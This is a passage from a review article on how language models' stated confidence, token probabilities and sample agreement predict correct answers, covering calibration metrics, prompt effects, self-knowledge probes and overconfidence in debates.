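where s is the standard deviation of the token probabilities and e is that of the errors. If s is 0.2 and e is 0.1, the correlation is 0.89. If further training pushes nearly all the probabilities close to 1, so that s falls to 0.02, errors of the same size reduce the correlation to 0.20. Crowding in the stated scores also destroys information. A model that states 9 out of 10 for every answer has no correlation to calculate, whatever it represents internally.

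Differences between model versions fit this explanation. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the average correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22, and the standard deviation of the stated scores in the 14-billion-parameter base models fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the average correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.13, and the standard deviation in the 8-billion-parameter base models rose from 1.16 to 1.32 points. In a statistical model of all the combinations, a wider spread of stated scores was also associated with a higher correlation. These associations don't show that spreading the scores out would make the signals agree more, and a wider spread was also associated with larger gaps between the two scores.

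Stated confidence also responds to features of the conversation that have no bearing on the answer, so crowding can't explain everything. Zhang and colleagues added remarks to the start of the prompt that criticised the model, praised it or had nothing to do with the task, such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy." All three kinds raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability. Asking the models to base their ratings on their final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

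The signals can agree and both be wrong. In one task, the models had to pick the humorous misspelling of an artist's or film's name. They did fairly badly, but their stated confidence and token probability correlated unusually strongly. The researchers suggest that both signals may have followed how familiar the spelling looked. Similarly, instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher correlation than base models on single questions (0.17 against 0.12, a difference that could be due to chance), but their stated confidence was clearly worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.29 against 0.19.

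*Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found closer agreement in one strong model, GPT-4. The researchers gave six models five sets of multiple-choice questions. They then showed each model its answer, described as coming from "a language model", and asked it to choose one of six phrases from "very certain" to "very uncertain". Agreement, measured by a rank correlation that depends only on the order of the scores, averaged 0.42 for GPT-4. It was close to zero on every set for the original GPT-3, but between 0.25 and 0.40 for a later version trained on human feedback. For two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Phi-2, it ranged from −0.14 to 0.15.

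Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have helped. Instruction tuning made no reliable difference in the 30 open models, which gives this suggestion little support. But the two studies used different models, scales and prompts, so neither can settle the question.

Token probability and sample agreement are much more closely correlated. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) measured how concentrated a model's probabilities were at the first meaningful word of its answer. It compared this score with semantic agreement, the share of ten further samples that had the same meaning as the answer. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 and averaged 0.67. Both signals come from the same probabilities, so this correlation is not independent evidence that either one measures confidence. Adding semantic agreement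 to the first-word score raised the AUROC by only 0.02 on average, and the first-word score alone needs one answer instead of eleven.

### How the prompt can change the winner

Stated confidence and token probability often rank the same answers differently, and researchers disagree about which ranking is more accurate. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) show that part of this disagreement comes from the prompt used to read the token probabilities. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 settings with at least 734 questions each. Each model gave a short guess and the probability that the guess was correct.

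They then kept the answers, stated probabilities and grades the same, and changed only the text in front of each answer when they computed its length-normalised token probability. The table gives averages over the 20 settings.

| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC of the token score |
|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 0.15 | 0.568 |
| The question with a request for a short guess | 0.56 | 0.722 |
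| The original prompt without its request for a probability | 0.66 | 0.759 |
| The original prompt, asking for a guess and its probability | 0.73 | 0.757 |

The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702 throughout. A researcher who used the bare question would conclude that stated confidence predicts correct answers better than token probabilities do, but one who used the original prompt would conclude the opposite. The better signal changed between these two prompts in 13 of the 20 settings, or in 8 counting only those where the difference between the signals was unlikely to be due to chance with both prompts.

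Asking for a short guess made the largest difference, while asking for a probability hardly affected the ranking. The short guess probably matters because a bare question leaves the form of the reply open. A chatbot might begin with "The film was directed by", so the probability of "David Fincher" as the opening words depends on the model's style as well as its knowledge. Asking for a short guess reduces the effect of style.

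The original prompt is the more sensible choice for judging a model's own answer, because the model produced the answer in response to it. Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of answers, which the models gave when asked only for a short guess. The token score for those answers had its highest AUROC, 0.775, in the prompt that had produced them. This is a practical reason for choosing a prompt, but it doesn't resolve Keeling and Street's objection about wording, since the average score for the same answers to the same questions rose from 0.15 to 0.73 when the prompt changed.

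Larger models showed the same shift, including one with 72 billion parameters. The shift was much smaller when the models chose a lettered option from a list, and the signal with the higher AUROC then stayed the same in every setting. Published results for free-form answers are therefore hard to compare. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 earlier studies, which used 15 methods in total. The studies clearly described the prompt for only 11 of the methods. The prompt asked for confidence in five of those and not in the other six.

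Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. Kim and Kang supplied answers to TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, and asked the models how likely each answer was to be correct. The models gave the standard form of the right answer 0.074 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer, and 0.114 more than another accepted form of the right answer. They gave that other form slightly less confidence than the wrong answer.

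### Studies with different winners

The clearest case for token probability comes from a medical study, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025). It tested nine models on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Each model replied with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, which got about 60% of the questions right.

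Token probability had the higher AUROC in all nine models, ranging from 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence. GPT-4o had the best result on both signals. At the token-probability cut-off that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones, it was right on 98% of answers above the cut-off and 66% of those below. The equivalent figures for stated confidence were 95% and 79%, so token probability was better at identifying answers that needed checking. The poor results for stated confidence also fit Kumaran's finding that it tracks a model's commitment to an answer better than whether the answer is correct.

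In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) reported much better results for stated confidence. They put 100 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and dropped one question whose answer was disputed. Confidence stated along with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. Asking for a probability of correctness in a separate request gave 0.920 and 0.959. They call this second measure P(True), but it is another form of stated confidence, because they had no access to token probabilities. The share of three further samples that matched the answer did worst, at 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude.

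These figures rest on very few errors, nine by DeepSeek and eight by Claude. Each DeepSeek error determines a ninth of its AUROC, so if one had ranked above every right answer instead of below them all, the AUROC would have dropped by 0.11. Two such changes would have been enough to erase stated confidence's lead over sample agreement.

The weak result for agreement also has a simple cause. All three extra samples repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. These errors had the highest possible agreement, so at best they tied with right answers, and a tie counts as half. Even if DeepSeek's other five errors had ranked below every right answer, its AUROC could not have exceeded

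(5 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 9 = 0.78

With more samples, some of these errors might have lost their unanimous support. Misconceptions that a model repeats every time would have kept it.

Gabriel and Wang also used TriviaQA, with smaller models, 1,000 questions and ten samples per question, and found a different order. The table lists the AUROC values from the three studies. For Gabriel and Wang, the token column gives their first-word score.

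| Study | Questions | Share right | Token probability | Stated confidence | Sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Medical, multiple choice | 57–89% | 0.70–0.87 | 0.51–0.70 | not tested |
| Gabriel and Wang | TriviaQA | 52–64% | 0.73–0.79 | 0.61–0.77 | 0.72–0.78 |
| Meyer and colleagues | TriviaQA | 91–92% | not tested | 0.94–0.96 | 0.77–0.79 |

Agreement performed about equally well in the two TriviaQA studies. Nearly all of the difference between their results comes from stated confidence, and the most obvious explanation is the choice of models. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash are much more capable than the three small open models Gabriel and Wang tested, the newest of which is from 2024. Even among the small models, the performance of stated confidence varied a lot, with an AUROC on TriviaQA of 0.61 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.77 for Qwen2.5 7B, where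 it was level with the first-word score.

The medical study does not directly contradict the result for Claude and DeepSeek, because the two studies share no models and Meyer and colleagues did not measure token probability. A new model's stated confidence could predict correct answers better than agreement across three samples does, but less well than its token probabilities do.

Grading errors may also explain part of the difference, because a right answer given with 95% confidence looks like severe overconfidence if it is marked wrong. Meyer and colleagues graded the answers automatically, then checked every apparent mistake by hand. Four of DeepSeek's 14 apparent mistakes were right answers. In one case, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, and the model had correctly said eight.

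A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If those four answers had the confidence of typical right answers, each would have beaten about half of the right answers and lost to the other half. Without the corrections, the AUROC would then have been about

(9 × 0.956 + 4 × 0.5) / 13 = 0.82

instead of 0.956. Gabriel and Wang relied on another language model to grade the answers, so similar errors could have lowered all their scores. The hand check was one-sided, however. The researchers did not re-examine answers that the program had marked right, so they could find false errors but not false successes.

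The best signal also depends on the type of question. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports that, on questions about tables of data, P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61 in three models. For Gemini, stated confidence reached 0.81 on the same questions, while P(True) was at chance. Phalod, by contrast, found that P(True) was the best score on hard science questions for three of his five models.

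### Accuracy and calibration

Comparing calibration across studies is harder still, because the ECE and the Brier score both depend on how many answers are right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, make the point with a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. If a share a of its answers are right, then

ECE = |a − q|

Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

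Suppose two models state 90% confidence in every answer. One gets 60% of the questions right and has an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33. The other gets 85% right and has an ECE of 0.05 and a Brier score of 0.13. The more accurate model looks far better calibrated, although neither adjusts its confidence to the question.

To separate the two factors, the researchers compared pairs of models in three ways. First, they used only questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Second, they reweighted the more accurate model's answers so that its accuracy matched the other's. For example, if one model is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, each right answer from the first counts 0.75 times and each wrong one twice. Third, they had both models rate the same pool of answers.

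These controls often changed which model looked better calibrated. The ranking reversed in up to 53% of comparisons between small and large models from the same family, depending on the signal, the metric and the control, and in up to 65% of comparisons between models with and without written reasoning. Reversals occurred with stated confidence, P(True) and sample agreement. This weakens Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models are better at expressing confidence, because some of the improvement in calibration may have come from getting more answers right.

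However, a reversal does not prove that the original ranking was wrong. Suppose that Model A states 80% confidence for every answer and gets 80% right, while Model B states 70% and gets 60% right, so Model A is perfectly calibrated and Model B is overconfident by 10 points. If a researcher reweights Model A's answers to an accuracy of 60%, its ECE becomes 0.20, twice that of Model B. Reweighting penalises Model A for confidence that matches its real accuracy. Yang and colleagues show that raw scores mix confidence with accuracy, but a user who will rely on Model A at its real accuracy should still look at the raw score.

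Accuracy is less of a problem when researchers compare two signals on the same answers from one model, because the share of right answers is then the same for both. But it can still determine which signal has the lower ECE. In Kim and Kang's study, token scores were too low with the bare question and too high with the original prompt. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 settings where a model got more than half of the questions right, while the bare question gave the lower ECE in every setting where a model got fewer than half right. Averaged over all 20 settings, the two prompts had almost identical ECEs (0.309 and 0.308) because large differences in opposite directions cancelled out.

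### The hard–easy effect

Stated confidence tends to change less than accuracy when questions get harder. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard–easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in language models. The preregistered study tested 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on six sets of questions. Across all questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but nearly all were underconfident on school science and reading comprehension.

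These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built another, called LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability for any guess. This avoids grading errors, as well as a problem in studies that label questions as hard because the model failed them. A model that fails every question in a group will be overconfident there whatever probability it states.

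When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, while the real probability was 9.6%. As the permitted error grew, overconfidence turned into underconfidence. A simple explanation is that confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does. For example, a model whose confidence is right at an accuracy of 70% but changes only half as much as accuracy will state 50% on questions it gets right 30% of the time, and 80% on questions it gets right 90% of the time. This alone is enough to produce overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

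The growth of overconfidence with difficulty varied greatly between models. The researchers measured it on a scale where 0 means that a model's confidence adjusts fully to difficulty and 1 means that it does not adjust at all. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so it stated practically the same confidence however hard the task was. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.053. The average was 0.73 for six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for five reasoning models.

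On LifeEval, the ECE was 0.04 for the reasoning models and 0.15 for the others. Accuracy cannot explain this difference, because the reasoning models' guesses had a 54.2% chance of being close enough, compared with 52.8% for the others. LifeEval therefore gives better evidence than most tests that reasoning models state more accurate probabilities. But a model can solve these problems by recalling mortality figures and doing some arithmetic, so it could state accurate probabilities about human lifespans and still misjudge its own knowledge of film directors.

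The hard–easy effect also makes it risky to generalise from one set of questions. DeepSeek's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.03 in Meyer and colleagues' study, where it got 91% of the questions right. A model that stated 91% for every answer would have been just as well calibrated on average, but it would look grossly overconfident on questions that it got right 30% of the time.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

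Researchers comparing two signals should compute both on the same answers from the same model. They break this rule if they compute the token probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own answer. When Kim and Kang did this deliberately, the AUROC of the token score rose from 0.568 to 0.617 with the bare question and from 0.757 to 0.783 with the original prompt. This improvement has no practical use, because anyone who has the reference answer doesn't need a confidence score.

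The researcher should also measure each signal with the prompt that will be used in practice, and report that prompt in full. A company that set a cut-off of 0.5 for token scores under Kim and Kang's original prompt would reject most of the same answers under the bare question. Stated confidence also changes with wording. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in different words, stated confidence crossed a cut-off of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

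A comparison of the two signals should use the same grading rule for both. Kim and Kang normally marked a response correct if it contained an accepted answer or formed part of one. When they required an exact match, average accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. The stricter rule changed the difference in ECE between the two signals by 0.18 with the bare question, always in favour of token probability, and by less than 0.01 with the original prompt.

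Comparisons also need to control for question difficulty. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) notes that an AUROC calculated over many problems mixes the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on the same problem with the ability to recognise which problems are hard. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the proposed method, which estimates confidence from a model's record on earlier tasks, beat stated confidence by 0.08 in AUROC. The lead shrank to 0.05 when the comparison included only pairs of answers to equally difficult questions.

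A single metric isn't enough to compare the signals, because the best signal can depend on the metric. In Ding's test of GPT-4.1 mini on 50 science questions, sample agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, but stated confidence gave the lowest average error rate when the least confident answers were dropped step by step. With so few questions, both differences could be due to chance. Researchers should report a measure of ranking and a measure of calibration, along with the uncertainty in the difference between the signals.

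By these standards, the medical study is the strongest comparison of stated confidence and token probability. Both signals came from the same reply to the same prompt, there were more than 2,500 questions, and token probability predicted correct answers better in all nine models. It also did so on further sets of questions in English, Chinese and French. This is good evidence that token probability is the better predictor when a model answers with a single letter and does not reason first. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Kumaran found that token probability lost this advantage in models that reason before answering.

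## Whether any signal is about the model itself

A confidence score can predict a model's errors simply because it reflects which questions are hard in general. Researchers can check for this by predicting whether model A's answers are right from A's own signal, then from the same kind of signal taken from model B. If B's signal works just as well, A's signal may contain nothing specific to A, and there is no reason to interpret it as self-efficacy.

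### Predicting one model's errors from another's signals

In 2023, outside researchers could not see the token probabilities of GPT-4 or Claude. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) paired GPT-4's answer to each multiple-choice question with the probability that Llama 2, a weaker open-weight model, gave to its own answer. The two answers could differ, so this score did not evaluate GPT-4's answer. They then calculated how accurate GPT-4 would be if it answered only the questions with the highest scores, averaged over every possible cut-off. This average would be 73.5% with random scores, and was 80.5% with GPT-4's stated confidence and 82.1% with Llama 2's probabilities.

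The comparison favours Llama 2 because it sets GPT-4's stated confidence against Llama 2's token probabilities. GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 for half of the questions, so its numbers could not rank the questions in that half. When the researchers mixed the two scores and gave Llama 2's a weight of only 0.001, which does little more than break ties, the mixture still worked well. The result shows that questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, but it does not show that GPT-4 lacked information about itself.

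Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made a fairer comparison. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. On the MMLU test, Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's predictions about Llama 78.2%. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have scored about the same. The tie is weak evidence that Llama has no self-knowledge, because both models may have learned little from the training.

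When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen predicted the correctness of both models better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which helps it recognise a wrong answer from any model. Training on other models' records also helped. A small model, Qwen3-8B, predicted Llama3.1-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.890 when trained on the records of eight models, compared with 0.857 when trained only on Llama3.1-8B's record.

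Two predictors can also tie even when one of them reflects real self-knowledge. Suppose models A and B are either both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions. A signal that perfectly tracked B's success would predict A's success on those 80 questions without containing anything specific to A. To remove this overlap, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) separately analyzed the questions that only one of the two models got right. They trained probes to predict a model's correctness from its activations at the end of the question, before it answered, and trained other probes to predict the same model's correctness from a different model's activations. The main tests used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

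A model's own activations gave no consistent advantage across all the questions. On the questions where the models differed, its own activations gave a small advantage for factual questions and none for mathematics. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliable between about a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it reflects whether this particular model manages to recall the fact, whereas the difficulty of a mathematical problem lies mostly in its structure, which any model can process.

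The advantage is smaller than it sounds. In an analysis that also included a larger model, the probe on Gemma 2 9B's own activations beat the best outside probe by 0.034 in AUROC on trivia, averaged over layers. This closed 6.8% of the distance between the outside probe and a perfect score of 1. The outside probe's AUROC must therefore have been about

1 − 0.034 / 0.068 = 0.50

and that of Gemma's own probe about 0.53. In the best layer, the same calculation gives about 0.56 for Gemma's own probe, which is still a weak signal.

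The test also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. If a probe on B's activations has learned to use B's success as a clue to A's, that clue is wrong on every question where only one of them succeeds. This exaggerates the advantage of probing a model's own activations, although the clue could mislead only if B's activations contained information specific to B. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that models contain some information about their own factual knowledge, but most of what predicts their errors is also available from other models.

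### Ratings of a model's own answers

Information about itself could also affect a model's confidence if the model treated its own answers differently from other people's. Chatbots process a conversation as turns labelled as the user's or the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They then asked six open-weight models how confident they were that the answer was correct.

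Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's. On MMLU, the average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for a scale of seven phrases. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". They point out that the tendency to agree with the user should have had the opposite effect.

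But most of these answers were not the models' own, because the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time. The average confidence in each of the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the scale, although only one option can be right. When the options were in the user's turn, the totals were 135% to 243%. The models therefore gave more confidence to an answer when it was in the assistant's turn, whether or not they would have chosen it.

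The wording of the percentage-scale prompt also differed between the conditions. It used "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. A model could infer from "your answer" that it had reasons for the answer, as a person might. That inference would usually be a good one, because if the model is right 70% of the time, an answer it really gave has a 0.7 chance of being right, compared with 0.25 for an option drawn at random from four.

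If the extra confidence came from an accurate assessment of the model's own ability, it should be largest in the most accurate models. For P(True), the pattern was nearly the reverse. The extra confidence was 31 points in Gemma 3 4B, which got 58% of the questions right, and 7 points in Qwen3 30B, which got 83% right. For stated percentages, it had no clear relation to accuracy. The chat format explains these results better than self-assessment does.

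Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced the ECE, and the researchers recommend it as a simple correction. Only a quarter of the options were right and the ratings were far above 25%, so nearly any method that lowered the ratings would have reduced the ECE. The ratings differed little between right and wrong answers in either position.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that a model's confidence in its answer depended markedly on whether it could see that answer. In the experiments, a model chose an answer, received advice and then chose again, sometimes with its first answer hidden. When the first answer was visible, confidence in it was mostly above 0.9, so supportive advice could raise it very little.

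A model can also favor its own answers when they aren't labeled. Kim and Kang put different answers in the same place in the prompt without saying who had written them. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4 percentage points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the right answer. They suggest that the model favors answers that agree with its existing beliefs, rather than recognizing its own work. If so, the preference is a sign of credence. It is small compared with the effect of the assistant's turn, though the two studies used different models and questions.

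### Whether the rating depends on the answer

Decision confidence should change when the answer changes. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) report in *ADVICE* that it barely changes in two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. They sampled up to 30 answers to each question, attached each answer to the question in turn, and recorded the probability the model gave to every point on its confidence scale. They then compared these distributions between pairs of answers and found that most differences were close to zero, where zero means the distributions are identical.

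Some of those pairs should have received the same confidence, because "Fincher" and "David Fincher" are the same answer. A model that states high confidence in everything will also show no difference between any two answers. Still, a rating that hardly changes from one director to another seems to depend more on the question than on the answer.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found something similar inside networks, where a small group of components raised stated confidence in whatever answer the model gave, largely regardless of whether it was correct. Adjusting only the ten most influential components improved calibration considerably.

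In Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, stated confidence seems to depend on more than the question. At the last token before the answer, Kumaran and colleagues could account for only about 20% of the variation in the confidence Gemma would later state, compared with about 75% just after the answer. If the rating depended only on the question, we might expect it to be more predictable before the answer. Hiding the answer's content also made the rating collapse, as described earlier.

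These findings may be compatible. Blotting out an answer leaves the model with nothing to evaluate, whereas Seo and colleagues replaced one plausible answer with another. A model could need an answer before it states high confidence but still be poor at telling a good answer from a bad one. Gemma 3 27B is also much larger than the models in their study and may be better at judging answers.

Models can be trained to make their stated confidence depend more on the answer they are rating. Seo and colleagues showed models a right and a wrong answer to the same question and trained them to give the right one more confidence, with the two ratings adding up to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.77 on trivia, which the training had covered, and from 0.51 to 0.69 on MMLU, which it had not. This brings stated confidence closer to decision confidence, but doesn't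 make it more about the model itself, because a model that had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones would rate anyone's answers just as well.

### Forecasts made before an attempt

Self-efficacy is judged before the attempt, so there is no answer to evaluate. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues measured something close to it with P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled many answers to each question from a model and trained an extra output of the network to predict the share that would be right. The predictions worked well on the kind of question used in training and partly carried over to other kinds, where they were poorly calibrated. The predicted share also rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint.

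P(IK) predicts the model's own success, but that alone doesn't make the prediction self-directed. An outside observer who saw a hint would also raise her forecast. The question-only predictors of Xiao and colleagues are a more general version of P(IK), and Qwen could predict Llama's success about as well as Llama could. The small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions is better evidence of the kind of information self-efficacy would need, because their probes also used activations from before the answer. But a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses this information when someone asks what it can do.

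People usually revise such forecasts after an attempt. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people and chatbots on tasks including trivia and a drawing game, and asked for estimates before and after. Both groups tended to be overconfident, but people were better at adjusting their estimates to reflect how they had just done. The chatbots, especially ChatGPT and Gemini, often failed to do so. This difference is important because Bandura treats past performance as a main source of self-efficacy.

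Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose a direct way to score a forecast. The model first states a probability q that it will answer a question correctly. It then answers the same question N times, and the forecast earns

score(q, (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N)

where aᵢ is 1 if attempt i is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is a rule, such as the Brier score, that rewards honest forecasts. If a model forecasts 0.7 and gets 11 of 20 attempts right, its success rate is 0.55 and the squared gap is 0.0225. A single attempt would have given a squared gap of 0.09 or 0.49, depending on luck. The rule needs an answer key, since a model that repeats the same misconception 20 times has a success rate of zero.

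Even this measure needs a substitution test, in which one model's forecasts are also scored against another model's attempts. Suppose model A answers a question about a film correctly 90% of the time and one about chess 30% of the time, while model B's success rates are reversed. A forecast based on average difficulty would be 0.6 for both questions, with a squared gap of 0.09 from either model's success rate. If A forecasts 0.9 and 0.3, the squared gap on each question is zero for A's attempts and 0.36 for B's. Forecasts that fit the model that made them much better than they fit an equally capable one would be good evidence of self-efficacy. Most questions will not separate the models this clearly, so a test would need many questions on which their success rates differ.

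Engineers who work on autonomous vehicles and robots have a similar concept, which Brett Israelsen, Nisar Ahmed and colleagues call "machine self-confidence". It is a system's assessment of its ability to achieve an assigned goal, given its uncertainty about the world, its own state and its own reasoning. One part of their score for it comes from simulating the system's plan many times and comparing the outcomes with the minimum that a user would accept. Machine self-confidence is self-efficacy rather than general self-confidence, since it always concerns a particular task.

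The engineers also avoid the dispute about mental states, because they define the score by how the system computes it. A delivery robot's score would fall if its battery were weak, even on a route easy for other robots. A language model has no comparable description of its own parts with which to simulate its performance. Its repeated attempts are the nearest equivalent, but someone has to run and grade them.

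### Confidence in winning a debate

Debates can test forecasts without an answer key, because two opponents cannot both be likely to win. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports policy debates between ten models, with three speeches per side. After each speech, a model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. In some debates, each model faced a copy of itself. The last column of the table gives the share of debates that ended with both sides rating their chances above 75%.

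| Set-up | After first speech | After last speech | Both above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Identical copies, told that the opponent is equally capable | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| The same, with each side's rating shown to the other | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |
| Identical copies, told that the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |

A strong model could reasonably expect to beat a weak one, but the two sides' ratings of their chances of winning should average 50%, for a total of 100%. In debates between different models, the total was about 146% after the first speech and 167% after the last. College students in an earlier study also overrated their chances, at 65% on average, though their ratings varied far more than the models' did.

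One possible explanation is that the two sides saw different evidence. Each model gave its rating before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round. After the first speech, it had seen one of its own speeches and none of its opponent's, and after the last, three of its own and two of its opponent's. The imbalance became less extreme as the debate went on, so it could explain a high first rating but not the rise.

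When copies of the same model debated each other, each copy gave its own side a better chance of winning. These forecasts were about the model in the sense that they depended on which side was its own, but they could not have reflected a difference in ability, because there was none. Models showed a similar bias when they gave extra confidence to answers in the assistant's turn. A model told to argue for a motion may also be continuing the text as an advocate would, and advocates usually sound confident.

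For anyone using such forecasts, the rise in confidence matters more than its cause. An agent that works on a task for hours produces a growing record of its own arguments and actions. If its confidence rises with the length of that record, as it did in the debates, it will be most confident when an error has had the longest time to do harm. The policy debates alone don't show that this happens to agents, because a programming agent can run its code and see it fail, while nothing outside the conversation shows a debater to be wrong.

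### A stable level of confidence

If a model had general self-confidence, its confidence level would stay similar across tasks and prompts and would differ from that of other models. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* found that four models, tested on five sets of questions, mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, always in multiples of five. That level is stable, but the models share it so widely that it could be a convention they picked up from human writing, and it hardly distinguishes a self-confident model from a less confident one.

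The debates come closer to a test of individual differences. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the lowest average first rating of the ten models in all four set-ups. The rank correlation between the models' ratings against other models and against copies of themselves was about 0.65, calculated from the paper's averages. The correlation between their private and public ratings against copies was about 0.75. This suggests that some models are consistently more confident debaters than others. But each average comes from only about a dozen ratings. All the debates also used the same six motions, so the result shows stability within one kind of task, not across domains.

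The level of the ratings was also easy to change. A sentence giving the chance as exactly 50% lowered the average first rating from 64 to 50. A person told the same thing might also say 50, since the statement is true and relevant. The result that Xu and colleagues found in GPT-4o, described earlier, is harder to justify. The model's confidence differed by 62 points between being asked for it with each answer and being asked how many of ten questions it could answer.

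Giving a model a persona has mixed effects on its confidence estimates. Telling a model that it was "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT" made little difference in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, but expert and layman personas changed the estimates in Xu and colleagues' study. The expert persona may have had more effect because it implies knowledge of the subject, while "confident" only describes a manner. This is a guess, since the studies also used different models.

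*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) offers some evidence that stated confidence is more stable in larger models. It asked models for their confidence using different scales and different words, such as "probability", "confidence" and "certainty", and the ratings correlated more strongly in larger models. Adding 20 points to every rating under one wording would not change the correlation, so this result is not evidence that the ratings stay at the same level across wordings.

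Low variation in confidence does not establish general self-confidence either. In Michael and colleagues' study of human lifespans, Claude Haiku 3 stated nearly the same confidence however hard the task was, but a person with stable self-confidence still doubts herself more before a hard exam than before an easy one. A better test would give several models tasks in different subjects, matched so that each model succeeds about equally often, and vary the wording of the request. If the models kept the same order of average confidence across subjects and wordings, that would be evidence of a general level. If rewording the request changed a model's average confidence by more than models typically differ from each other, the level would reflect the prompt rather than the model.
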